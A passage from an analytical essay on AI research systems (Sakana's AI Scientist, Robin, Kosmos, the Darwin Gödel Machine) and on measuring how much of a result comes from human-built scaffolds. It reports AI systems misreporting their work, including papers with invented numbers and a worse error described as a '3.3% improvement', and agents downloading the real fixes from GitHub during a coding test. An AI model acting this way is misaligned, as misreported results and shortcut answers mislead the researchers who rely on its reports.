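The first version, which *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes, needed a template, a small working program that trains a model on a standard task. It then went through four stages:

1. *Idea.* A language model proposes changes to the template and searches a database of papers, discarding ideas that look too much like existing work.
2. *Code and experiment.* A coding assistant edits the template and runs up to five experiments, with up to four more tries at any that crash.
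3. *Paper.* The model fills in a blank conference paper section by section, using its notes and plots.
4. *Review.* A model scores the paper under a conference's guidelines for reviewers.

One template trained a small network to reproduce four patterns of dots, including a circle and a dinosaur. It contained the data, the network, the training procedure and a measure of how closely the copies matched the originals. According to the prompt, the model would get no other data. For one paper, the system split the network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for details, and reported a 12.8% lower error on the dinosaur. The paper described an increase in error on another pattern, from 0.090 to 0.093, as a "3.3% improvement."

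The people who wrote the template had chosen the topic, made sure the code ran and decided what counted as success, but they hadn't thought of the two branches. The system therefore had more freedom than BACON, which could only combine the quantities in its table, though it was still improving a program someone else had set up.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, measured how much work this preparation takes. They had to write a template for their topic, energy-efficient recommendation software, and supply two starting ideas, though they had expected to give the system only a prompt. The template took 15 hours, brainstorming, reviewing and refining took about 10, and installation took 5.

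The system added ten ideas and judged all 12 to be new, although several were well-known techniques. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to compare splitting the data into two, three, four and five parts, but the system used two parts every time. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, though it missed the most serious faults.

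These failures are partly due to the model Beel and colleagues used, an early version of GPT-4o. On Sakana's dot-pattern template, GPT-4o completed papers for 16 of 51 ideas, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 37. Beel and colleagues also tried only one template. Still, their test is good evidence that the first version of Sakana's system couldn't be trusted to check its own work.

### What the tree search replaced

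The second version, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), had no templates. The model started from a short research proposal and wrote its first program itself. The researchers also replaced the single line of experiments with a tree search, which develops several programs at once.

Suppose the system writes three programs to test whether a new training penalty helps a network learn. The first crashes, so the system marks it as buggy and may try to repair it later. The other two run, and a model compares their results and plots to choose which one to extend. Each program can lead to several new ones, so a bad early choice doesn't ruin all the later work.

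People still decided what the search should do at each of its four stages: get a simple version working, tune its settings, run the main experiments, and carry out ablations. Each stage has a rule for when to stop. The second, for example, ends when training has stabilized and the program has run on at least two datasets. The prompt also lists ten example datasets.

So the tree search replaced code for one topic with a method for a whole field. The four stages suit almost any machine learning experiment and don't indicate what it will find. But a system that planned its own research would also have to work out that it should tune the settings before running the main comparison.

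### Three papers out of 37

In 2025 the team submitted three papers generated by the second version to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings with lower standards, and this one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. Its theme was ideas that had unexpectedly failed. The organizers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

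The system wrote every word of the three manuscripts, which the abstract of the 2025 paper calls "fully autonomous," but Yamada and colleagues report that people picked the most promising outputs at each stage.

| Paper submitted | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help networks combine what they know | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 | Above the bar |
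| Wrong labels in training data | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | |

The team first checked that an idea suited the workshop and that current models could carry it out. They then checked that the code ran and tested the idea, and finally that the paper had no broken citations, missing figures or similar defects. For the pest paper, they also found suitable datasets, rewrote the prompt to favor practical fields such as agriculture, and chose the one idea out of 136 that fitted the pest data.

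The paper about the training penalty received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw every AI-written submission.

The paper had serious flaws. About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, so the test couldn't properly measure how well the network handled new ones. The paper also described the penalty unclearly. The team's internal review warned that readers might think the penalty applied to the network's hidden state (its running memory) when it applied to the input, and the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake. The team judged the paper good enough for a workshop but thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

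Yamada and colleagues argue that their filtering only saved money, since the system would have written the same three papers anyway, along with many worse ones. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that people wrote the papers, but it doesn't show how often the system writes a good one.

### How selection changes the apparent success rate

Suppose that 5% of a system's papers are good, and a person reads 40 of them and publishes the best three. On average, two of the 40 will be good, so a person who judges perfectly would publish those two and one bad paper. Allowing for variation between batches, an average of 60% of the published papers will be good, which is 12 times the system's success rate.

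Selection has just as large an effect on the chance of having at least one success to announce. Three papers picked at random would include a good one only 14% of the time, but the best three of 40 would include one 87% of the time. A reader who sees only the three published papers can't tell whether the system is usually right or the person who chose them is a good judge.

Real judges are much less reliable than this. In a 2021 experiment, the organizers of another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, sent some submissions to two separate committees. Measured against the other committee's decisions, a committee accepted 17% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 52% of those it should have accepted. Sakana's Automated Reviewer has different weaknesses. On recent ICLR papers, it accepted 52% of the rejected ones and turned down 17% of the accepted ones. If these error rates also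 applied to the 40 papers in the example, the results would look like this:

| Who chooses | Papers chosen | Good papers among them |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge who picks three | 3 | 2 (67%) |
| A human committee | About 7 | About 1 (13%) |
| The Automated Reviewer | About 21 | Between 1 and 2 (8%) |
| Someone who picks three at random | 3 | Usually none (5%) |

The Automated Reviewer would barely improve on the system's initial 5%, so it couldn't replace the team's selection. The human committee's row shows that when most of a system's papers are bad, even a paper that has passed peer review is more likely to be bad than good. Programming contests avoid much of this problem because the example tests weed out most of the bad programs.

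We can't work out the AI Scientist's success rate from its one acceptance. At least one of the 37 write-ups was good enough for the workshop, so the rate was at least 1 in 37, or about 3%. It might have been much higher, because 24 of the write-ups were about the same idea as the successful paper, and the reviewers saw only one of those 24. The Nature article added no new submissions. It reports that papers from newer models got higher scores in the same scaffold, but those scores came from the Automated Reviewer.

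### Scientists choose, Robin ranks

In biology, people usually have to do the experiments themselves, which gives them another chance to choose which ideas to pursue. Google's AI co-scientist is the simplest case. Scientists set a research goal, and the system, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as a "dedicated partner," generates, debates and improves hypotheses. The scientists then decide which to test. Some of the drugs it suggested for a type of leukemia inhibited tumor cells in the laboratory. But experts had helped choose the candidates, so the share that worked reflects their judgment as well as the system's suggestions.

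Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, makes more of the choices. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin then followed a fixed workflow. It read about the disease, proposed ten possible mechanisms and ranked laboratory tests for studying them. The top-ranked test measured how well certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then proposed 30 drugs that might help, and a language model ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

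The researchers tested the top five, so they relied on Robin's ranking far more than Sakana's team relied on its reviewer. But they changed the experiment, using fluorescent beads as the debris because these were easier to get than the material Robin had suggested. They also told Robin what kind of analysis to run on the results. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis depends heavily on prompts written by experts.

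After a second round with ten more drugs, Robin's best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. According to Robin's analysis, cells treated with ripasudil took up 7.5 times as many beads as untreated cells, but according to a human analysis of the same data, they took up only 1.75 times as many. The difference would matter to anyone planning a clinical trial. Analysts of this kind of data have to decide which cells to count, and their choices can change the result.

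The claims about Robin became more modest between the 2025 preprint and the Nature version. The preprint said that Robin automated "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and had identified "a novel treatment." The Nature abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), says that Robin automates hypothesis generation and data analysis and that it found "promising therapeutic candidates." The later wording better fits a drug that has worked on cells in a dish. FutureHouse's own announcement, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, still calls the work "end-to-end," although people did all the laboratory work.

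### How often Kosmos is right

Kosmos, which several of the same researchers built at the company Edison Scientific, works only with existing data. A scientist provides a dataset and a goal. Kosmos then runs for up to 12 hours, repeatedly analyzing data, reading papers and choosing its next tasks. It keeps its findings in a shared store that its developers call a world model, and writes three or four reports at the end.

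In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The experts had to reproduce each statement or find support for it without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate: 85.5% of those about data, 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation.

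A typical finding in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 statements. At the overall error rate, around five of them would be wrong, and the wrong ones would tend to be the interpretations, the part most readers care about. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos often mistakes statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones, and that finding the valuable ones takes experts a lot of time.

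People also did important work before the runs. One dataset came from brain cells of people who had died with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers had already arranged the samples in an order that closely tracked the buildup of tau, a protein that forms tangles in the disease. This ordering helped Kosmos a great deal, much as BACON's designers helped BACON by giving it the right two columns. Kosmos then looked, without being told to, for a point along the sequence where another group of proteins starts to decline, and found one.

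Kosmos's most impressive result came from data on aging mice. The researchers asked why neurons in one brain region are especially vulnerable and chose a hardier region for comparison. Kosmos found that a family of genes called flippases gradually becomes less active in the vulnerable neurons. It proposed that this leaves an "eat-me" signal on the cells' surface, which prompts the brain's immune cells to remove them. The people who had collected and analyzed the data hadn't noticed this. The researchers then found the same pattern in another group's mouse data and a similar trend in human cells. By Block's test, the idea was Kosmos's own, even though people had chosen the question and the comparison.

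It's hard to say how typical this success is. Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries and mention that early runs for three of them gave different results when people had prepared the data differently. Repeated runs don't always reach the same discoveries. The 79.4% figure comes from three reports that the developers considered representative. Nobody has published the share of all Kosmos runs that lead to a discovery worth reporting.

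### Research without fixed stages

By 2026 Kosmos's developers had removed much of this structure. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, explain that the old version sent each task to a specialized agent with hand-made tools. It also started a huge investigation for every question. When someone asked whether they could take two Claritins (an allergy pill) in one day, it used patents and clinical trials to build a complex model of how the body processes the drug.

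The new version is a single agent that writes and runs code, and it now decides which steps a problem needs. It still has a harness to run that code and a large collection of scientific software that people prepared for it, although the developers say that models have become so good at writing and running code that they can "do away with the harness and constraints of tools."

This reduces the human share in one way but may increase it in another, because scientists can talk to the new agent throughout a run, whereas they couldn't intervene in the middle of an old Kosmos run. A scientist who says "that result looks wrong, try the other dataset" is giving the kind of live help that Lenat gave EURISKO. Anyone assigning credit for a discovery made with the new agent therefore needs a record of the conversation.

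The division of work between humans and AI is clearer in a result from particle physics. Physicists had long assumed that a certain kind of interaction among gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, has a strength of zero in the simplest approximation. A group of physicists working with OpenAI showed that the strength is not zero in one special case (Anthropic, 2026). The physicists worked out the answers by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions quickly became enormous. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A scaffolded version of GPT-5.2 then independently derived the same formula and proved it.

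The physicists chose the question and prepared the examples, and the model found the general rule. The rule was new to everyone, unlike the laws that BACON recovered. The model was solving one well-defined problem, so it didn't have to go through the stages from idea to finished paper.

The biggest difference from the AI Scientist is how people can check the result. Anyone with the right training can go through a proof line by line, or compare the formula with the cases that the physicists worked out by hand. If the proof holds, the formula is true no matter how many attempts failed first, although selection can still make the model look more reliable than it is. By contrast, three reviewers could read the whole training-penalty paper and still not know that the test data overlapped with the training data.

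Checking is difficult even when researchers build the test themselves. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined 193 questions from a benchmark that asks AI agents to make discoveries in biological data. A standard calculation on the supplied data could settle only 22 of them, and the data didn't support the benchmark's official answer for four of those 22.

The same researchers designed a stricter test with the remaining 18 questions and four problems in genetics. They give the agent the same prompt each time but change the data, in some cases so that the correct answer changes in a known way. An agent that repeats the old answer is probably relying on memory or guesswork instead of the data. The test includes two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and a specialized biomedical agent, Biomni. Claude Sonnet 5 runs in both Claude Code and Biomni, so comparing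 the two can help separate what Biomni's specialized scaffold adds from what the model can already do. People still choose the questions in this test, but they don't select the agent's best answers.

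## How can the human share of a result be measured?

Comparing Claude Code with Biomni is one way to work out what a scaffold adds. Researchers can also remove parts of a scaffold, combine several models with several scaffolds, try a scaffold on tasks its designers never saw, or estimate how much of the solution it contains. These methods measure different things, and none gives a single number for the human share.

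### Removing one part at a time

The estimate that o1-ioi gained 57 points from its selection rules came from a kind of ablation. This method works well when the parts of a system do separate jobs, but it can be badly wrong when their jobs overlap.

Suppose a sentence in the cipher pipeline's prompt says that the messages run backwards, and the code also gives the model a reversed copy of each message. If we remove the sentence, the model can still work from the reversed copy. If we remove the copy, the model can follow the sentence and reverse the message itself. The score stays the same both times, so it looks as if neither part matters, yet the pipeline may fail if we remove both. When a system instead needs two parts together, removing either one reduces the score to zero, so each seems to deserve all the credit.

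An ablation also measures only the size of an effect. A memory file and a stored answer might each add 30 points, and we couldn't tell from the scores which gain came from the stored answer.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

Testing several models in several scaffolds shows whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, recommend testing at least two models in each of at least two harnesses (scaffolds), with the same tasks, limits and scoring throughout. In the made-up example below, each model is tested with a scaffold and without one.

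| | No scaffold | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5 | 20 |
| Strong model | 40 | 50 |

Going from the weak model alone to the strong model in the scaffold raises the score by 45 points. If we add the scaffold first, it contributes 15 points and the better model contributes 30. If we change the model first, the model contributes 35 points and the scaffold 10. The scaffold adds less to the strong model because that model can already do some of what the scaffold helps the weak one do.

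Neither order is more correct than the other, so the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, averages a part's contribution over every possible order. The scaffold gets (15 + 10) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points and the model gets 32.5, which add up to 45. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which applies the method to an agent's tools, lists its attractive properties, including that the shares always add up to the total and that parts that contribute equally get equal shares.

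The credit each part gets still depends on what we choose to measure. *AgentSHAP* measures how closely an agent's response with some of its tools resembles its response with all of them. A tool that reliably led the agent to the same wrong answer would therefore get a high value.

The order in which parts are added matters even more when there are more of them. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common components: planning instructions, tools, memory, a reasoning format and self-reflection. A small Llama model solved 24% of a set of school math problems with all five, and 42% without the planning instructions. An ablation would therefore attribute an 18-point loss to planning, but its Shapley value was a loss of only 5.7 points, because planning did less harm in most other combinations.

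A component can help in one combination and hurt in another. On questions that require facts from several articles, the reasoning format lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.215 for an agent that had only tools, but raised it from 0.193 to 0.220 for an agent with tools and reflection. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Liu found the same kind of reversal in 18 of the 20 largest interactions. By contrast, *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) reports that modules with high Shapley values reliably improved performance when combined.

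The values also depend on the model. On the same questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well with tools alone as with all five components.

### Why there is no single percentage

In the example with two models, the scaffold's 12.5 points are 28% of the total gain. We can change this percentage without changing the strong model or the scaffold, so it is not a reliable measure of how much credit humans deserve.

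Suppose we start from an even weaker model that scores 0 with or without the scaffold. The total gain is now 50 points. The scaffold contributes nothing if we add it first and 10 points if we add it last, for an average of 5, or 10% of the total. The final system is the same, but the scaffold's share has fallen by almost two thirds.

The measured share also depends on the scale used for improvement. Going from 5% to 20% is arguably a bigger improvement than going from 40% to 55%, since it quadruples the number of successes. Some researchers therefore use the logarithm of the odds of success instead of percentage points. On that scale, the scaffold's share in the original example is 33%.

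The scaffold's share of a score differs from the human share, because people chose the strong model's training data and a model may have written some of the scaffold. A Shapley value can divide the score between the model and the scaffold without showing where the ideas in either came from.

### What three studies found

Starace (2026) published predictions before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a test of general research tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. A second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and a third makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

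The largest difference was 28 points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. These figures leave out attempts that failed because of an error in Anthropic's interface. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the difference to 14 points, but leaving them out may have removed some of the harder questions, so the true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions differed by only 6 points.

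Opus gained the most from the structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan first, 23 points below its best result.

The 28 points don't measure the effect of planning alone, because ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about equally from those two scaffolds even though they organize the work differently, so the tools may explain much of the difference.

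Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in accuracy. They ran two models in three coding harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 tasks. The harnesses got nearly identical instructions and the same 15-minute limit. For each model, the harnesses' pass rates were 0 to 8 points apart, and only the 8-point difference came close to statistical significance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

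That ratio may reflect differences in how tokens are counted as much as differences between the harnesses. With the Qwen model, Goose reported about 28,000 tokens per solved task. It solved about half the tasks and took 18 turns on average, or roughly 750 tokens per turn. A harness normally sends its instructions and the history of the task with every request, and 750 tokens is hardly enough for the instructions alone. Goose's count probably omits much of the repeated text that OpenCode's count includes. Vats and Golev also mention differences in token accounting as a likely part of the explanation.

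In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach and colleagues analyzed only published results, covering 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which usually tests each model in one general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In some cases, switching scaffolds made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed.

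They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after adjusting for price and benchmark. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because stronger models usually cost more, so adjusting for price probably removes some of the models' effect. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether the scaffold is good or the benchmark is easy.

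### Why their answers differ

Vats and Golev compared three scaffolds, all finished products that can edit files, run commands and see the results. Gundlach and colleagues instead compared one general scaffold with others mostly built for a particular benchmark, and they point out that a baseline without tools would have made many of the others look amazing.

The measured human share depends partly on which models are tested. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. The variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. But they had deliberately picked models with similar scores, and their simplest harness couldn't retry a failed tool call. Adding a fourth model that scored about 20% in every harness would have made the variance between models far larger than the variance between harnesses. They don't claim that their ratio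 is universal, and they limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability.

They also report that pairs of models swapped ranks in six of nine comparisons. Three of those six swaps depend on a difference of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

Chance variation between runs is a problem for most of this research, so Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the same model in the same harness more than once and used the difference between runs as a baseline. They tested seven models in three coding harnesses. Repeating a run typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, as did switching the harness. Switching the model changed the outcome on 26%.

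In one exception, a Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a long response gets cut off. In another, a DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of those harnesses on the hardest tasks. These effects depend on the combination of model and harness, so it makes little sense to attribute them to either one alone.

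Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Vats and Golev's 50 tasks are therefore too few to rule out a substantial effect. Chance may, however, have inflated Starace's 28-point difference, because it is the largest of many, each between a model's best and worst scaffold.

| Study | Scaffolds compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
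| Starace | Three ways to organize the work, one with different tools | 3 to 28 points between best and worst |
| Vats and Golev | Three finished coding products | 0 to 8 points, about 40 times the tokens |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A general scaffold and mostly benchmark-specific ones | Up to 100 times cheaper at the same accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | A minimal harness and two improved versions | 8.5 to 13 points |
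| Liu and Han | Three finished coding products, with repeated runs | Mostly within 5 points, with a few larger exceptions |

The results are fairly consistent with each other if scaffolds matter most when they provide something essential that the model lacks. Once every scaffold has working tools and adequate memory, differences in accuracy are usually small.

### Trying tasks the designers never saw

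A scaffold built around particular tasks should help less with held-out ones. To test this, we can measure its gain over a plain harness on both sets. If it adds 30 points on the tasks its designers worked with but only 5 on new ones, most of the help was probably specific to the first set. Comparing gains is better than comparing scores, because the new tasks may be harder.

This test can understate the human share of a bespoke pipeline's result if all the new tasks are of the kind the pipeline was built for, such as next year's coded messages. The held-out set therefore also needs tasks of other kinds.

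It can also make a general harness look as if it was designed for particular tasks. With the DeepSeek model, OpenCode led by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 points on Liu and Han's larger set of easier ones, although nobody had designed OpenCode for the hard tasks. When the Duke harness failed on an unfamiliar ARC game, the cause may likewise have been the model's limits rather than overfitting by the designers.

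Even when a task is new to the designers, the model may have access to the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had internet access, and in 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, they downloaded the actual fix from GitHub. No one had put those fixes into the scaffold. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access.

### How much of the solution is in the scaffold?

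The methods so far measure effects on scores, but Chollet's 2019 paper also proposes measuring supplied knowledge directly, using algorithmic information theory. In this theory, the information in a piece of text or code, written H, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros contain very little information, because a short program can print them. H(A given B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A when it already has B. If B contains a copy of A, this length is close to zero.

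Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough. A system's *priors* are the fraction of S that its makers have supplied in advance:

priors = [H(S) − H(S given the starting system)] ÷ H(S)

*Generalization difficulty* is the fraction of S that is still missing after practice. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples:

generalization difficulty = H(S given T) ÷ H(S)

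Suppose the practice messages in the cipher contest all use a shift of three, but the contest messages use other shifts. T might reverse the text and undo a shift of three, while S has to find the right shift for each message. If S is 1,000 bits long and turning T into S takes 400 bits, the difficulty is 400/1,000, or 0.4.

That version ignores what the developer knew. For developer-aware generalization, Chollet also counts the starting system as given:

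developer-aware difficulty = H(S given T and the starting system) ÷ H(S)

If the scaffold already contains S and a 10-bit program is enough to point to it, the priors are (1,000 − 10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.99. The developer-aware difficulty is then at most 0.01, so the system has almost nothing left to work out.

Chollet's measure of intelligence combines these quantities. Leaving out the averaging and weighting, a task contributes

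skill × developer-aware difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

where experience is the relevant new information that the system gets from practice. With perfect skill counted as 1, the pipeline that contains S gets about 0.01, even if it decodes every message. Compare a system that starts with 100 bits of S, gets 500 from practice and has to bridge the last 400 by itself. It also decodes every message, but it gets 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

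The formulas treat the model and the scaffold as one starting system, so they don't show whether the solution came from the model or the scaffold. To isolate the scaffold's contribution, we could calculate how much adding it to the model reduces the missing information. A Pokémon walkthrough would contribute almost nothing to a model that has memorized it, but a lot to one that hasn't.

No one can calculate these quantities exactly. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for determining which will eventually stop. Gurevich (2024) explains in *On a measure of intelligence* that no program can even estimate H for every text to within a fixed margin of error.

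Gurevich also shows that the fractions depend on the programming language. Suppose a task's difficulty is 1 ÷ 100 in one language, and another language makes every program a million bits longer. In the second language, the difficulty is 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, which is almost 1. We could agree on one simple language, but the estimation problem would remain. He concludes that the theory is better as inspiration than as a literal foundation.

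*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) develops Chollet's idea into a measure of the information that a learner's built-in assumptions must supply beyond the training data. The amount depends on which set of possible solutions the researcher chooses to consider.

A deeper problem with using H to measure the value of a hint is that it counts the length of a program but ignores how long the program takes to run. A short program can factor a 1,000-digit number by trying every possible divisor, though this could take billions of years. Because the program is short, the factors contain almost no extra information by this measure once the number is given. A scaffold that listed them would therefore count as supplying almost nothing, even though it could save the model an infeasible amount of computation.

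A more practical method is to replace the suspected knowledge with useless text of the same length. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, did this with simulated customer service tasks, such as returns and exchanges. Some agents got a prewritten plan for the specific task. Others got the same number of words from the store's policies in random order. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. Because the texts were equally long, length can't explain the improvement. The experiment measures how useful the information was, but not how much information the plans contained.

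### A large gain can come from very little knowledge

The customer service plans were specific to each task, yet they helped only modestly. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a much larger improvement from a harness that supplied no solutions. In the experiment, a coding agent had very little room for its conversation history. The revised harness shortened old tool results as the space filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 (17 percentage points). When the agent had plenty of room, it solved similar numbers of tasks on this benchmark with the original and revised harnesses.

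| | Small gain | Large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Little task-specific knowledge | Most harness changes in Liu and Han's study | Lewis's memory management, OpenAI's two settings on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Much task-specific knowledge | Zhang, Xu and Chen's prewritten plans | The program that replays human moves |

The objection to bespoke pipelines applies to the bottom row, and especially to the replay program. The size of the gain from a scaffold isn't evidence of whether people supplied the solution. A large gain is a good reason to inspect the scaffold, but the gain can be small even when people supplied a good plan, because the model may be too weak to use it or strong enough not to need it.

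### What a developer would have to disclose

Outsiders often can't make this inspection. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers on how fully they described the test, the harness, the model settings, the costs and the failures. The eight papers about agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four papers about older kinds of test. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. A single auditor assigned the scores, so another might have judged some papers differently.

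Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that would list a harness's tools, memory, retry rules, checks and points of human approval. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) would add any changes to the harness during a run. Both proposals would make results much easier to compare, but to judge the human contribution, an outsider also needs to know what the designers had learned about the task. A developer would have to disclose at least:

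- the exact model, its settings, and whether it had internet access;
- every prompt, tool, rule and stored file in the scaffold, with a note of who or what wrote each one;
- which tasks, solutions and earlier results the designers had seen, and when they last changed the scaffold;
- any training on the test or on similar tasks;
- the number of attempts, including failed and abandoned runs, and how the final answer was chosen;
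- everything people did during the run, such as giving hints, restarting the system or fixing the code;
- scores for the same model in a plain harness and for other models in the same scaffold, with repeated runs;
- results on held-out tasks, including some of a different kind;
- the tokens, time and money spent.

The record of what the designers had seen is probably the hardest to check. A prompt such as "try working backwards" might be ordinary advice, or it might come from someone who had just read the solution. Companies may also refuse to publish their prompts or training data. They could still let an independent tester freeze the scaffold, choose new tasks and run the comparisons, which would at least measure how well the system performs without further help from its designers.

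## Does the objection survive when AI designs the scaffold?

Models now often write parts of scaffolds. This gives defenders of AI results a reply to the objection about bespoke pipelines, which assumes that people solved the hard part in advance. If a model did that work and wrote its solution into the scaffold, people can't take the credit, and the AI result seems to be evidence about the model after all.

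The answer depends on whether we judge the pipeline or the model that wrote it. Suppose a model studies a hundred failed attempts at the coded messages, notices that the messages run backwards, and writes a program to reverse them. Its pipeline could be identical to one a person wrote, and it would fail just as badly if the organizers started swapping neighboring letters. But the model might be able to write another pipeline for the new encoding. To find out, we would have to change the encoding and let the model try.

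### How a model searches for a better scaffold

Most systems of this kind use some version of the same loop:

1. Start with a simple scaffold, such as a model with one tool for running commands.
2. Run it on practice tasks and save the scores and logs.
3. Give a model the logs of some failures and ask what went wrong.
4. Have a model change the scaffold. If the agent keeps forgetting what it has tried, for example, the model might add a file for notes.
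5. Run the new version on the practice tasks.
6. Keep it if it scores better, or store it alongside the older versions, and repeat.

In the 2024 paper *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune used a language model as a "meta-agent" that wrote new agents as code, tested them on a benchmark and used the results to write more. EURISKO ran a similar loop in 1981, except that Lenat removed the bad ideas himself every morning. The ADAS meta-agent never changed, so it got no better at designing agents.

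### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that limit by having a coding agent edit its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change on programming tasks.

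Its first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and a crude editor that could only replace whole files. Over 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive, had it modify itself, and added the new version if it could still edit code. The chance of choosing an agent was proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working descendants)

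where the descendants are the versions made directly from that agent. An agent that solves half the tasks but already has nine descendants gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves only a fifth of the tasks but has none gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to try it. This matters because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible.

Zhang and colleagues ran separate searches on two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems in Python software for agents to fix, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the search with parts removed.

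| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full search | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best SWE-bench agent from the search did about as well as the leading human-designed open-source agent. It could edit individual lines, make several attempts and use another model to choose the best one. The search took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Two other versions of the search, one with a fixed meta-agent and one that kept only the latest agent, cost about $10,000 each, so some of the full search's advantage may come from extra computation.

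The scores in the table are also somewhat inflated, because the system picked its best agent using the same tasks. On the whole of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points rather than 24.

To find out whether the improvements were general, Zhang and colleagues moved the finished agents to other models and to the other benchmark.

| Search that produced the agent | Test | First agent | Best agent |
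|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

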